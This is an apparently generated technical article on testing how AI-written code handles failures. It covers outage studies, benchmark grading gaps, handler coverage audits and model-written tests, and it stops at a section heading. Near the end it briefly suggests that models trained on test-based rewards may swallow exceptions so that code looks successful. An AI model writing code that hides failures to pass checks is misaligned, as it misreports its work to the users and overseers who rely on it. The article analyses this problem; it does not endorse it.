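# Evaluating AI-generated code on how it handles failures

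## Failure paths and their part in severe outages

Evaluating AI-generated code on how it handles failures means finding out what a program written by a language model does when something it relies on goes wrong. For example, a network call may time out, a reply may get lost, a user may enter a malformed date, or the operating system may kill the process halfway through writing a file. This is a kind of software testing, and most of its methods are older than language models. Models now write a large share of new code, and researchers compare them mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks where an answer counts as right if it passes the attached tests. Developers use similar tests in training, rewarding a model when its code passes. Most of these tests run the code while everything it relies on is working.

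A short Python function shows what such tests can miss. It charges a customer's card and stores the receipt:

```python
def pay(order, gateway, db):
    try:
        receipt = gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)
        db.save(order.id, receipt)
    except Exception as exc:
        log.warning("payment problem: %s", exc)
    return "paid"
```

The function does its job if the card is valid, the payment gateway answers and the database accepts the record. A program's normal path is the statements it runs when every input is valid and every call succeeds. Suppose the gateway's operator has let a security certificate expire. The call to `charge` raises an exception, Python jumps to the `except` block, which writes a line to a log, and the function returns "paid". The shop then ships goods that nobody has paid for. The statements that a program runs, or should run, after something it depends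 on has gone wrong are its failure path.

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the root cause, such as the expired certificate. It produces an error, which is an abnormal state or signal, such as the exception. A failure is a malfunction that a user or operator notices, such as a parcel leaving the warehouse unpaid for. An error handler is the code that runs in response to a signalled error, and a good one stops most errors from becoming failures. The handler in `pay` is a second fault, harmless until the first one occurs. It produces a silent failure, in which an operation fails while the program reports success. It also treats a failed charge and a failed database write the same way, though they need different responses. If the charge goes through and the database then rejects the record, the customer has paid but the shop has no record of the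 payment.

An ordinary unit test, a small automated check of one function, would supply a fake gateway that accepts every card and confirm that `pay` returns "paid". The test passes, so by the usual standard the function has functional correctness: it gives the required output on the test's inputs when all its dependencies work. Coverage, the share of executable lines or branches that a test suite runs, hints at the gap, because the test runs three of the four plain statements in the function's body and skips the only one in the error handler. Even full coverage would not show that the function handles the failure correctly, because a second test could make the gateway fail, run the log line, and pass because no exception escaped. That test would need a better oracle, the rule by which a test decides whether the observed behaviour is right.

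### The 2014 outage study

How much these mistakes matter depends on how often they contribute to serious failures. The fullest evidence comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a University of Toronto study that traced 198 failures in five distributed systems. Such systems spread data or computation over many machines and are supposed to keep running when some of the machines break. The five, all widely used in production, were the databases Cassandra and HBase, the file system HDFS, the data-processing framework Hadoop MapReduce, and Redis, which keeps data in memory for fast access.

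The researchers drew the 198 failures at random from a pool of 17,216 reported ones. They included only high-priority tickets from 2010 or later, and dropped tickets where the same person reported the problem and was assigned to fix it, since those probably came from testing rather than real use. Two inspectors classified each case separately, then agreed on a classification, and the team reproduced 73 by hand.

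Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. Nineteen of these involved data loss, 17 were unexpected crashes, nine left the system hanging and two slowed it severely. Only one was an incorrect result, the symptom that functional tests most directly check for, compared with 43 of the 150 milder failures.

The paper is best known for finding that in 44 of the 48 outages (92%), the system mishandled a non-fatal error that the software had explicitly signalled. An initial fault (broken hardware, a bad setting, a bug) led to a thrown exception or a failed system call. The system could have survived that error, but mishandling it caused an outage. In all but one of these cases, the developers had written a check for the error, so they knew the call could fail but got the response wrong. In three of the other four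 outages, servers mistakenly sent out fatal exceptions that shut down every client. In the fourth, a bug switched off the caching of network address look-ups and slowed the whole service.

The table gives the breakdown by Yuan and colleagues, with the percentages converted into approximate numbers of cases.

| What went wrong | Share of the 48 | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The handler did nothing, or only wrote to a log | 25% | 12 |
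| A handler for too broad a class of errors shut down the cluster | 8% | 4 |
| The handler still contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment | 2% | 1 |
| A mistake specific to the system, which shows whenever the handler runs | 23% | 11 |
| A complex mistake in a situation that the developers had not foreseen | 34% | 16 |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% | 4 |

The first three rows make up the 35% that the researchers called trivial, because a reviewer could spot them without knowing the system. One of the twelve do-nothing handlers has the same structure as the one in `pay`. When an HBase table grows past a certain size, the database splits it into regions by removing the old region's entry from an index and then creating the new regions. In this case, an unreliable file system made the split fail. The handler logged "split failed" and the program carried on with the old region gone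 from the index and no new regions in its place, so users lost the data. The fix was to retry the split inside the handler.

The "TODO" case happened in MapReduce. After a rare restart of the Resource Manager, the component that assigns machines to jobs, a handler received an error. The handler contained a "TODO" comment and a log message about shutting down, but no code to shut down or clean up. Jobs hung across a 4,000-node production cluster, and the user who reported the problem had to log in to each node to kill the leftover processes. The patch added the missing clean-up call.

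An error handler in HDFS had the opposite flaw of doing too much. The machines that store data register with a central machine, the namenode, and a programmer wanted them to exit if their software version did not match. But the handler caught `Throwable`, which in Java covers practically anything that can go wrong. When a temporary glitch in the namenode raised a different exception that only required a retry, every storage machine in the cluster shut down.

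The 23% are mistakes that take some knowledge of the system to recognise, but any test that ran the handler would expose them. In one HBase case, a rare exception led straight to code that aborted the whole cluster, so a test that triggered the exception would have crashed every time. Triggering it is the hard part, so Yuan and colleagues advised starting from the handler and working backwards to a test. By contrast, a test that ran the handler in `pay` would expose the mistake only if it also checked what the function had reported. The 34% are harder still to catch. In one case, a client machine with faulty memory reported to the HDFS namenode that nearly every block of data it read was corrupt. The namenode accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as lost for everyone. That handling was sensible for most damaged blocks, and a tester would have had to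 imagine a client that was itself broken to find the problem.

Yuan and colleagues also found that a unit test could reproduce 153 (77%) of the 198 failures in their full sample, which included non-catastrophic ones. The figure is plausible given that 74% of the failures followed with certainty from the right sequence of events, 98% needed no more than three machines, and none depended on the specific contents of users' data. But the researchers already knew which failures they were trying to reproduce. Most of the failures needed at least two events, usually in a specific order, and the paper's example unit test starts a miniature HBase cluster of three processes. The five projects had already used unit tests, random error injection and automatic bug finders, so the sample consists of failures that those methods had missed. The 77% therefore indicates how easy a test is to write once somebody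 knows which test to write, not what share of the failures ordinary testing would have caught beforehand.

### What the figures imply

The study's results for non-catastrophic failures are quoted less often. Incorrect error handling played a part in only 25% of these 150 failures, or about 38, compared with 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Together, that makes roughly 82 failures that involved incorrect error handling, about two fifths of the sample. Of those, 54% were catastrophic, compared with a little over 3% of the other 116.

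The gap between 54% and 3% reflects how these systems are built and should not be generalized to all error handlers. The systems contain a lot of code whose only purpose is to keep them running when a part fails. Four of the five, for example, elect a new master machine when the old one dies. A bug usually stays local unless it breaks this recovery code, in which case it can bring down the whole system, so recovery failures were bound to be common in the catastrophic group. A billing script on a single computer has no such protection, and an arithmetic mistake on its normal path may do as much damage as a bug in an error handler. An older study, which Yuan and colleagues cite, found a smaller difference in the same direction. It attributed 21% of all field failures of IBM's MVS operating system between 1986 and 1989, and 36% of the high-impact ones, to incorrect error recovery.

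The sample is also uneven, with HBase contributing 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures and Cassandra only two. This has little effect on the 92% figure. Even if all four exceptions came from the other systems, error handling would still account for 23 of the 27 catastrophic failures outside HBase, or 85%. The finer breakdown is less reliable because some categories contain only a dozen cases or even one, so the 2% is weak evidence. Treating the 48 failures as a simple random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97% for the 92% figure.

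A more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledged, is that they studied failures, and a handler that works doesn't produce one. HDFS alone had 2,652 `catch` blocks, Java's error handlers, and the study can't show what fraction of them were wrong. It also doesn't cover misconfigurations well, because users tend to report those on discussion forums instead of the issue trackers the sample came from.

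Yuan and colleagues also raised an objection to their own classification. In a large distributed system, a program can reach most of its code from some error handler, so almost any bug might count as "incorrect error handling". They replied that a reader can detect many of the bugs by looking at the handler blocks alone. This reply works well for the trivial 35% and reasonably well for the 23% that show up as soon as the handler runs. It is weaker for the complex third, where the fault can lie some distance from any `catch`. A figure of 58%, the sum of the two easier groups, holds up against the objection.

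People wrote all of this code, and the reasons they neglected their error handlers are fairly well understood. Yuan and colleagues thought that developers often believe an error will never occur or cannot work out what it would mean, and that they put new features first when a deadline is close. Yuan's team found five empty handlers in the source of Aspirator, their own tool for detecting empty handlers. They had added them just to make the code compile. George V. Neville-Neil, who writes a programmers' column under the name KV, argued in 2017 that managers and programmers tend to regard only the part that does the job as "the code". He noted that Java's compiler requires programmers to do something about many kinds of exception, but that a programmer in a hurry can satisfy this requirement with a comment.

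### Outages since 2025

The 2014 sample is old, and the large internet companies have changed a great deal since then. Their internal failure records are private, but some publish post-mortems, which are detailed accounts of what went wrong in an outage. In several recent ones, error handling was central to the outage.

On 29 May 2025 Google added a new check to Service Control, the program that authorises requests to its cloud services. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers released the change region by region, but the new code could run only after a certain kind of policy change, so it never ran during the rollout. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use the missing data, and Service Control crashed and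 restarted repeatedly around the world. The outage affected companies including Shopify and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google blamed the lack of "appropriate error handling" and of a feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn the change on gradually.

This only loosely matches the 2014 finding, in which developers had nearly always written a check but got the response wrong. Google's engineers had written no check at all. The second half of the outage fits better. Engineers finished switching off the faulty code within 40 minutes, but in the larger regions the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Service Control did not use randomised exponential backoff, which means waiting for an increasing and partly random time before each new attempt. One region took up to two hours and 40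 minutes to recover. Yuan and colleagues had noted much the same omission in Amazon's 2011 outage, where storage nodes that could not find free space kept searching without slowing down.

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 is a closer match. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its services scores each request for the likelihood that it comes from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a configuration file that the scoring program reads. The program normally used about 60 entries and had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code that checked the limit returned an error. In the programming language Rust, a function that can fail returns a value marked as either a success or an error. The calling code used `unwrap()`, which extracts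 the value if it is a success and otherwise makes the program panic, that is, stop abruptly. Visitors to sites that depended on the scoring module got error pages, and core traffic took about three hours to return largely to normal. A program can survive an oversized configuration file, for example by keeping the previous one. Here the program aborted in response to a non-fatal error, which fits the 2014 pattern.

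Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling program to a new one at the time, and the old version received the same bad file. It gave every request a bot score of zero without showing any errors, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. A monitoring system that counted error pages would have detected the failure in the new version but missed the one in the old version.

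Less than three weeks later, the old program failed instead. Cloudflare's engineers had used a killswitch, a mechanism for disabling a misbehaving rule, on a type of rule to which they had never applied it. The program correctly skipped the rule but then looked for the result the rule would have produced. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage affected sites behind about 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. The mistake had been in the code for many years. The new program, written in Rust, did not have it, and the company credited languages with strong type systems, which make a programmer deal with a possibly missing value before the program will compile. The November outage shows the limits of that protection. Rust did require the programmer to deal with a possible error, but a call to `unwrap()` was enough for the code to compile.

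Other recent outages fit this pattern less neatly. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). The job handled the input badly, but no exception seems to have been involved. Google Cloud (2026) traced its October outage in London to the control logic for backup generators. One power feed had failed and the other was disconnected for repairs, but the sensors were on the live side of the open switch, so the controller detected a healthy supply and never started the generators. The standby controller ran identical logic. The fault was in a failure path, but reviewing `catch` blocks would not have found it.

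Microsoft's 24-hour outage in November 2026 began with a bug that made overloaded servers seize up as processes competed for the same locked resources. As designed, its traffic system sent users to healthy servers, which then seized up too, until more than 80% of the affected group had stopped responding, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Each redirection was reasonable on its own. Some outages are unrelated to how code handles failures, such as those caused by drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, which are also on Haranas's list for 2026.

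A handful of post-mortems can't confirm or refute the 92%. Companies choose which outages to explain and how fully. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, gathered the public information on nine large outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. For several, including those at United Airlines and Marriott, he found almost nothing about the mechanism. The published accounts do establish that mistakes like those reported in 2014 still get past well-funded engineering teams and cause outages that millions of people notice.

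The Google and Cloudflare outages of 2025 are not evidence about AI-written code, because neither company attributed the faulty code to a model. The code in the 2014 study predates coding models. Models might still make the same mistakes, since they learned to program largely from code that people wrote, including empty handlers, and an empty handler can pass a test suite that never makes a call fail, just as it can pass Java's compiler. But a model might do better than a tired programmer, since its training material also includes good handlers and advice about them, and writing them takes it little effort.

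Two questions follow, and they need separate evidence. The first is whether the tests and rewards that people use on coding models miss mistakes in error handling. The second is whether models make such mistakes, and whether they do so more or less often than people. A benchmark with no test that reaches a handler might still do little harm if models write handlers well anyway, and models might write poor handlers for reasons unrelated to how anyone tests or trains them. The first question is easier to start with because it requires only the tests and a record of which lines they run.

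## Finding out which failure paths the existing tests reach

A benchmark score reflects how code handles a failure only if the benchmark's tests trigger that failure. The same is true of a training reward based on such tests.

### How benchmarks grade code

The early benchmarks consist of small, self-contained functions. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 Python problems. *CodeAssay* (2026) notes that MBPP, from the same year, pairs each prompt with a reference solution and three test cases. A typical test compares the function's output with the expected one, as in `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. The usual score, pass@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. These functions rarely call anything that could time out or refuse a connection, so their failures come mostly from bad input. A failure path therefore affects the score only if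 the test writer included a bad input and decided what should happen, for example that `median([])` raises a `ValueError`.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, replaced these exercises with real projects. It pairs resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python repositories with the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that resolved them. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model doesn't see. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other, the regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

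Later benchmarks have kept this scheme. SWE-Bench Pro uses longer tasks but still requires a solution to pass new tests without breaking old ones. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adds Java, C++ and new kinds of task, such as writing tests and responding to code review, but grades bug fixes as SWE-bench does.

Such a grade can cover a failure path if the issue is about one. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a complaint that the web framework Django queried its database even when the username was missing. The developers' fix returns early if there is no username or password. Another concerns a Django validator that wrongly accepted usernames ending in a newline. Both issues are about bad input, but an issue about a mishandled timeout could add a test that simulates a timeout. The regression tests can also cover a failure path if the project's developers had already written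 a test that makes a call fail.

Tests are unlikely to cover a failure that the issue doesn't mention and the developers didn't consider. Suppose an issue asks for a new payment method, and the model writes a function like `pay`, whose handler still produces "paid" when the card is declined. The developers wrote their tests for their own version of the feature, and may not have included one in which the gateway fails. Every test must also pass on the developers' own fix, known as the reference patch. If the reference patch ignores a failed database write, no test in the benchmark can penalise a model for ignoring it too.

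Writing more tests does not remove this ceiling if the reference patch remains the standard. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to write new tests for patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. A new test counted only if the model's patch failed it and the reference patch passed it. These tests overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but the figure doesn't show how many of those patches mishandled a failure. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes "coverage gaps" in SWE-bench, where no test runs some of the code that a patch affects. It strengthens the tests partly by writing plausible but wrong patches for them to catch.

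### How many benchmark tasks contain a handler

Even a perfect set of tests can run a handler only where a task calls for one. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, studied CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects, each with a human-written solution. Only about 3% of these solutions contained a `try`-`catch` block. Because the researchers left out tasks where the model's code did not compile, each model's comparison covered 153 to 172 tasks, so the 3% represents roughly three to five functions.

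The 3% rate is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. Li and colleagues considered it reasonable because foreseeable problems are best handled with guard clauses, which reject bad values before the main work starts. Some of CoderEval's tests do reach these clauses. In one of the paper's examples, a model's code failed its tests because it did not check for missing arguments. The 3% therefore measures the use of one construct in one benchmark, and a function can handle bad input well without that construct. The low rate does suggest that CoderEval provides little information about what happens when a call fails, since a guard clause runs before the call and cannot catch a connection that drops during it.

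Li and colleagues also reported that 43.1% of model-written code was less robust than the human version. They based this on conditions, the individual true-or-false checks in statements such as `if` and `while`. They added the conditions found in both versions to those found only in the model's, divided by the number in the human version, and subtracted one. They counted a negative result as less robust. Since that sum is the model's total number of conditions, 43.1% is the share of functions in which the model wrote fewer conditions than the person did. Either a missing guard clause or a shorter algorithm would cause that.

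The researchers examined the lower-scoring functions more closely and attributed over 90% of the deficiencies to missing conditional checks. The four models were small models from 2024, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The models used `try`-`catch` in 1% to 3% of functions, about as often as people did.

### Auditing a test suite

Anyone who has the code and its tests can measure how much of the failure handling the tests reach. The audit has four steps:

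1. List every call that leaves the code under test, such as network requests, database queries and file operations, and write down how each can fail.
2. List the code that responds to failures. Besides `catch` and `except` blocks, this includes guard clauses, statements that raise exceptions, and checks on returned error values in languages such as Rust.
3. Run the whole test suite with a coverage tool, such as JaCoCo for Java or pytest-cov for Python.
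4. Report coverage for handler lines separately, and mark every failure on the first list that no test causes.

Suppose a billing module has 40 executable lines, six of them in error handlers, and its tests run 34 lines.

| Part of the module | Executable lines | Lines run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside handlers | 34 | 34 | 100% |
| Inside handlers | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole module | 40 | 34 | 85% |

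Overall coverage is 85%, which would satisfy many teams. Deleting all six handler lines would raise it to 100%, so a team that watches only the overall figure is rewarding the removal of error handling. A new test that made the payment gateway time out and ran three of the six lines would raise overall coverage only to 92.5%, but it would raise handler coverage from zero to 50%.

Coverage tools do not usually make this split themselves. Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, built a Java tool that finds the `try`, `catch` and `finally` blocks in the source code and matches their line numbers to JaCoCo's report. For Python, a short script can do the same with the file that `pytest --cov --cov-report=json` produces:

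```python
import ast, json

report = json.load(open("coverage.json"))
for path, lines in report["files"].items():
    in_handler = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            in_handler.update(range(node.body[0].lineno, node.end_lineno + 1))
    run = in_handler & set(lines["executed_lines"])
    missed = in_handler & set(lines["missing_lines"])
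    print(path, len(run), "of", len(run) + len(missed), "handler lines run")
```

For a file containing only `pay`, tested with a gateway that always works, it would report that the tests ran none of the one handler line. The script leaves out `try` blocks because they run on the normal path, and including them can hide the problem. In the 27 Java libraries that Lima and colleagues measured, the median coverage was 83% inside `try` blocks but only 45% inside `catch` blocks. (They counted compiled instructions instead of lines.)

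Real projects can look much like the billing module. The tests of Apache Commons Compress, a library for reading and writing archive files, covered 85% of its code but only 18% of the code in its `catch` blocks. Commons DBCP, which manages database connections, had 846 `catch` blocks, more than any other library in the study. Its tests covered 70% of the code overall but only 3% of the code in those blocks. Commons Lang did much better, with 82% coverage in its `catch` blocks. The researchers chose long-lived libraries with a good reputation, so typical projects may well do worse.

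Three mistakes can spoil an audit. The most serious is to rely on the coverage report alone. If nobody wrote a handler, the report has no lines to mark as untested, so only the list of external calls can reveal the gap. The second is to assume that a test checks every line it runs. The log message in `pay` is a counterexample. The third is to overlook that some coverage measures exclude untested code from the start. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for writing tests that reproduce bugs, counts a changed line as executable only if the project's original tests or the reference tests run it. If neither set of tests triggers a handler, its lines are left out of the calculation, and a model's tests could score 100% without making anything fail.

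### What agents leave untested

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) did something close to this audit on real work by coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to edit a codebase with little supervision. They collected 4,882 pull requests, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python, from Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Only about half of the pull requests that changed non-test code also changed tests.

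The coverage results come from a smaller group of pull requests, 213 from 10 Java repositories and 1,664 from 34 Python ones. The researchers included only accepted pull requests whose code they could build, from repositories with at least ten pull requests by agents. They ran each project's full test suite and recorded which of the new lines it executed, then removed the agent's own tests and ran the suite again. Without the agents' tests, the suites executed 61.5% of the new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In most of the pull requests that included test changes, those changes did not raise coverage of the new code.

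They also labelled each new line by the kind of statement it contained. The table shows how often no test ran each kind of line, even with the agents' tests included.

| Kind of line | Java lines | Missed | Python lines | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 43 | 86.0% | 1,356 | 81.0% |
| Throw or raise | 80 | 67.5% | 536 | 82.3% |
| Method call | 403 | 36.7% | 4,516 | 73.6% |
| Return | 367 | 39.8% | 2,189 | 71.4% |
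| Assignment | 671 | 16.1% | 9,472 | 63.1% |
| Continue | 2 | 0.0% | 204 | 90.2% |

Dipongkor and colleagues concluded that error handling is the weakest spot in both languages, but the strength of the evidence differs between the two. The contrast is large in Java, where the tests missed only about a quarter of all the lines outside the try-catch and throw categories. But the 86.0% miss rate comes from only 43 lines, of which the tests missed 37. If the lines were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 93%. The real uncertainty is larger, because a test that never triggers a handler misses all of that handler's lines together. The ten Java repositories were also much smaller than is typical of the full dataset.

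The Python data includes plenty of lines, but the gap between error-handling lines and other lines is smaller. The existing tests missed 81.0% of try-catch lines, 17 percentage points more than the roughly 64% they missed outside the two error-handling categories. They missed an even larger share of lines containing `continue`, which skips to the next item in a loop. In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, the existing tests did not run any of the new lines. Most of the 81.0% therefore reflects a general lack of testing, and a smaller part is specific to error handling.

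The figures are harder to interpret because each line took the label of the innermost piece of syntax that contained it. A log message inside an `except` block may therefore have counted as a method call. In that case, the try-catch category in Python would consist largely of the lines that open `try` and `except` blocks. Python runs the `try` line even when nothing goes wrong, so mixing the two would make the tests look better at reaching handlers than they are. The paper doesn't give the split, but if half the 1,356 lines were `try` lines and the tests missed 64% of those, they would have to miss 98% of the `except` lines to produce the overall 81%.

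The study has no human baseline either. Lima and colleagues provide a rough one. In the median library they studied, the tests missed 55% of the code in `catch` blocks. That is well below 86%, but the libraries were mature and their developers had had years to add tests, while the agents' lines were new. Lima and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey in which about 70% of software companies did not test their exception handling and had no specific technique for it. People neglect this code too, and the available figures don't show whether agents neglect it more.

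### Tests written by models

A pull request's failure paths may go untested because the agent wrote no tests, or because its tests covered only the normal path. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility by explicitly asking models to write tests. Four models, including GPT-5.4, wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions under four prompting methods, producing 14,320 sets of tests. Of these, 10,329 ran properly and contained real checks.

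To find out whether the tests checked a `catch` block, the researchers emptied it and ran the tests again. The block scored one if the tests failed and zero if they still passed. The study contained 3,257 such cases, and the average score on those the researchers could alter was 0.100, so the tests still passed with an empty handler in about nine cases out of ten. Empty handlers also contributed to several of the catastrophic failures in the 2014 outage study. The average score was higher for statements that throw an exception (0.475) and for `if` conditions (0.448).

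The low score partly reflects how the researchers measured it. A zero may mean that the tests never reached the handler, or that they reached it and checked nothing. If a handler only writes to a log, emptying it changes nothing that a unit test would normally check. The researchers had also removed the functions from their original projects, which may have made some exceptions hard to trigger. PIT, a standard tool that makes small changes to Java code and checks whether tests detect them, gave a much higher score of 0.445 for `catch` blocks, though it could alter fewer than half of them.

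Handlers may be hard for models to test because making a dependency fail requires some set-up, such as a fake object that throws an exception, whereas passing a null input, meaning a missing value, takes one word. When Shi and colleagues asked Gemini-3.6-flash to plan its tests before writing them, the share of relevant cases in which it tried a null input doubled from 31% to 62%, but its score for `catch` blocks rose only from 10% to 11%. The highest `catch` score for any combination of model and method was 18%, for GPT-5.4 with a tool that uses coverage reports to guide further tests.

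Even tests that reached an exception did not always check its type. When the researchers made a function throw a different type of exception, the tests detected the change in about 62.5% of the cases that could be scored. A test that accepts any exception would miss the change. Shi and colleagues say the pattern resembles a bias towards normal inputs in human-written tests, but they cite earlier work for this and did not score any human-written tests. Their comparison set of simpler functions contained no `catch` blocks, so it could not show whether complexity was the cause.

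### Faulty tests and missing tests

The best-known criticism of SWE-bench Verified concerns a different problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training and partly because many of the tests were faulty. Experienced engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the task description.

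These flaws cause tests to reject correct code, which makes models look worse than they are. A missing failure test has the opposite effect, because it lets code with a bad handler pass. The 59.4% is therefore not evidence that the benchmark has too few failure tests. It also doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because the audit covered only problems that a strong model had struggled with.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. One category of broken task has tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's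 tasks, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%. The category covers tests that don't fully check the requested feature, so a task would not count as broken just because its tests never made a call fail.

The OpenAI audits also show why a benchmark's makers can't simply add failure tests to existing tasks. A test can fairly grade failure behaviour only if the task description states what is required or at least makes it possible to infer. If an issue describes only a new payment method, for example, a hidden test that requires exactly three retries after a timeout is unfair, and OpenAI would count it as a flaw.

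### Benchmarks that do test failures

A few recent benchmarks grade failure behaviour directly. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unstated requirements by showing the model the tests. The benchmark removes the statements that throw exceptions, and the conditions around them, from 304 Java methods in 75 projects. The model has to put this code back so that the developers' 640 exception tests pass, without breaking the ordinary tests. GPT-5 Mini succeeded on 95.0% of first attempts when it had extra information about the code, such as which lines each test ran, and on about 83% when it had only the method and the exception tests. Even a fairly small model can therefore write this kind of code when the tests specify what should happen. The benchmark doesn't show whether a model would do so unprompted, and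 it mostly tests signalling an error, which is easier than recovering from one.

Other researchers cause failures in the environment where the code runs. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026), coding agents built systems of small networked services, and the researchers then caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashed services, database outages and wrong clocks. They measured whether the systems produced signals that would alert an operator, so a system could score well and still lose data. *Safe by Accident* (2026) tests whether data stays correct when a program crashes partway through its work. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) tests complete generated applications for robustness, among other qualities. It describes one that started normally but broke on those tests.

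These benchmarks test how AI-written code handles failures, but such tests are still uncommon enough that a recent review, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), gives them no category of their own. It sorts code benchmarks by correctness, readability and maintainability, efficiency, and security. Failure handling could come under correctness or security, but a reader could not tell from the review which benchmarks cover it.

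The evidence of systematic neglect is therefore strongest for tests that models write themselves, where Shi and colleagues measured it directly. For agents' pull requests, the evidence is a large gap in a small Java sample and a modest gap in a large Python one. For the main benchmarks, the neglect is inferred from how they grade and from the habits of the developers whose tests they reuse. None of these studies measured how many handler lines the tests in HumanEval, SWE-bench or SWE-Bench Pro run.

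That measurement would take fairly little work: apply each reference patch, run the tests with a coverage tool and split the report. SWE-bench might even do well, since it draws on established projects and some of the libraries that Lima and colleagues studied tested their handlers well. The measurement would still miss handlers that the reference patches should have but lack, because finding those requires a statement of what the code should do when each call fails.

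## Writing down what the code must do when something fails

A failure specification lists, for each kind of fault, what a program must do and what it must leave unchanged. Without one, testers have no obvious way to tell whether the program responded correctly to a failure. If an issue asks for a function that finds the median of a list, anyone can work out that `median([3, 1, 2])` should return 2. But few issues specify what should happen if the list comes from a server that is down, and several responses may be reasonable.

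One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns a Django form widget that crashed with an `OverflowError` when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the hidden test passes only if the widget returns the string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. For other invalid dates, the widget returns what the user entered. A fix that did the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

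Without a specification, testing tools apply a default rule. JUnit, a widely used Java testing framework, reports an error when an unexpected exception escapes from a test. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) describes this as an implicit oracle. The rule works for a crash on valid input, but not when a function should raise an exception to signal a problem to its caller. The rule would favour `pay`, which swallows every exception and returns "paid".

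### Five responses to an error

A program that receives an error has five basic options, which it can combine.

| Response | Right when | Damage when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Propagate the error to the caller | The caller is better placed to decide what to do | A minor problem makes a finished operation look like a failed one |
| Retry | The fault will probably pass and repeating the call is harmless | The program does something twice, or overloads a struggling service |
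| Fall back to a default value or a second source | The substitute is good enough and the program discloses it | Users act on wrong data, or a second system collapses under the extra load |
| Undo partial work | Some steps succeeded, a later one cannot, and the earlier ones are reversible | The undo also fails, or removes something that others already rely on |
| Stop the process | Carrying on could corrupt data, and something will restart the program | One bad request or file takes the service away from everybody |

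Fallbacks are especially hard to judge because they can work for months before they do any harm. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage from around 2001. The company's retail website had begun to show shipping speeds, which each web server read from a local cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. When all the caches failed at about the same time, the queries locked up the database. Every page on the site stopped loading, and work stopped at Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

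Amazon now almost always avoids fallbacks and, where possible, lets the caller handle the error. It considers crashing sensible when an ordinary program on a single machine runs out of memory, since the machine is probably about to fail anyway. But in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, stopping was the wrong response to an oversized file.

Programs can handle errors too little or too much. Too little handling lets a recoverable error become a failure, as when a brief network glitch loses a customer's order, but this usually gets noticed because something crashes. Too much handling hides errors that the program has not resolved. *AIRA* (2026), an inspection framework for AI-written code, lists several forms of this, including swallowed exceptions, very broad `catch` blocks and degraded results returned without warning. A model may be more likely to write such code if its training rewarded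 it for avoiding visible crashes.

### An order function and its failure specification
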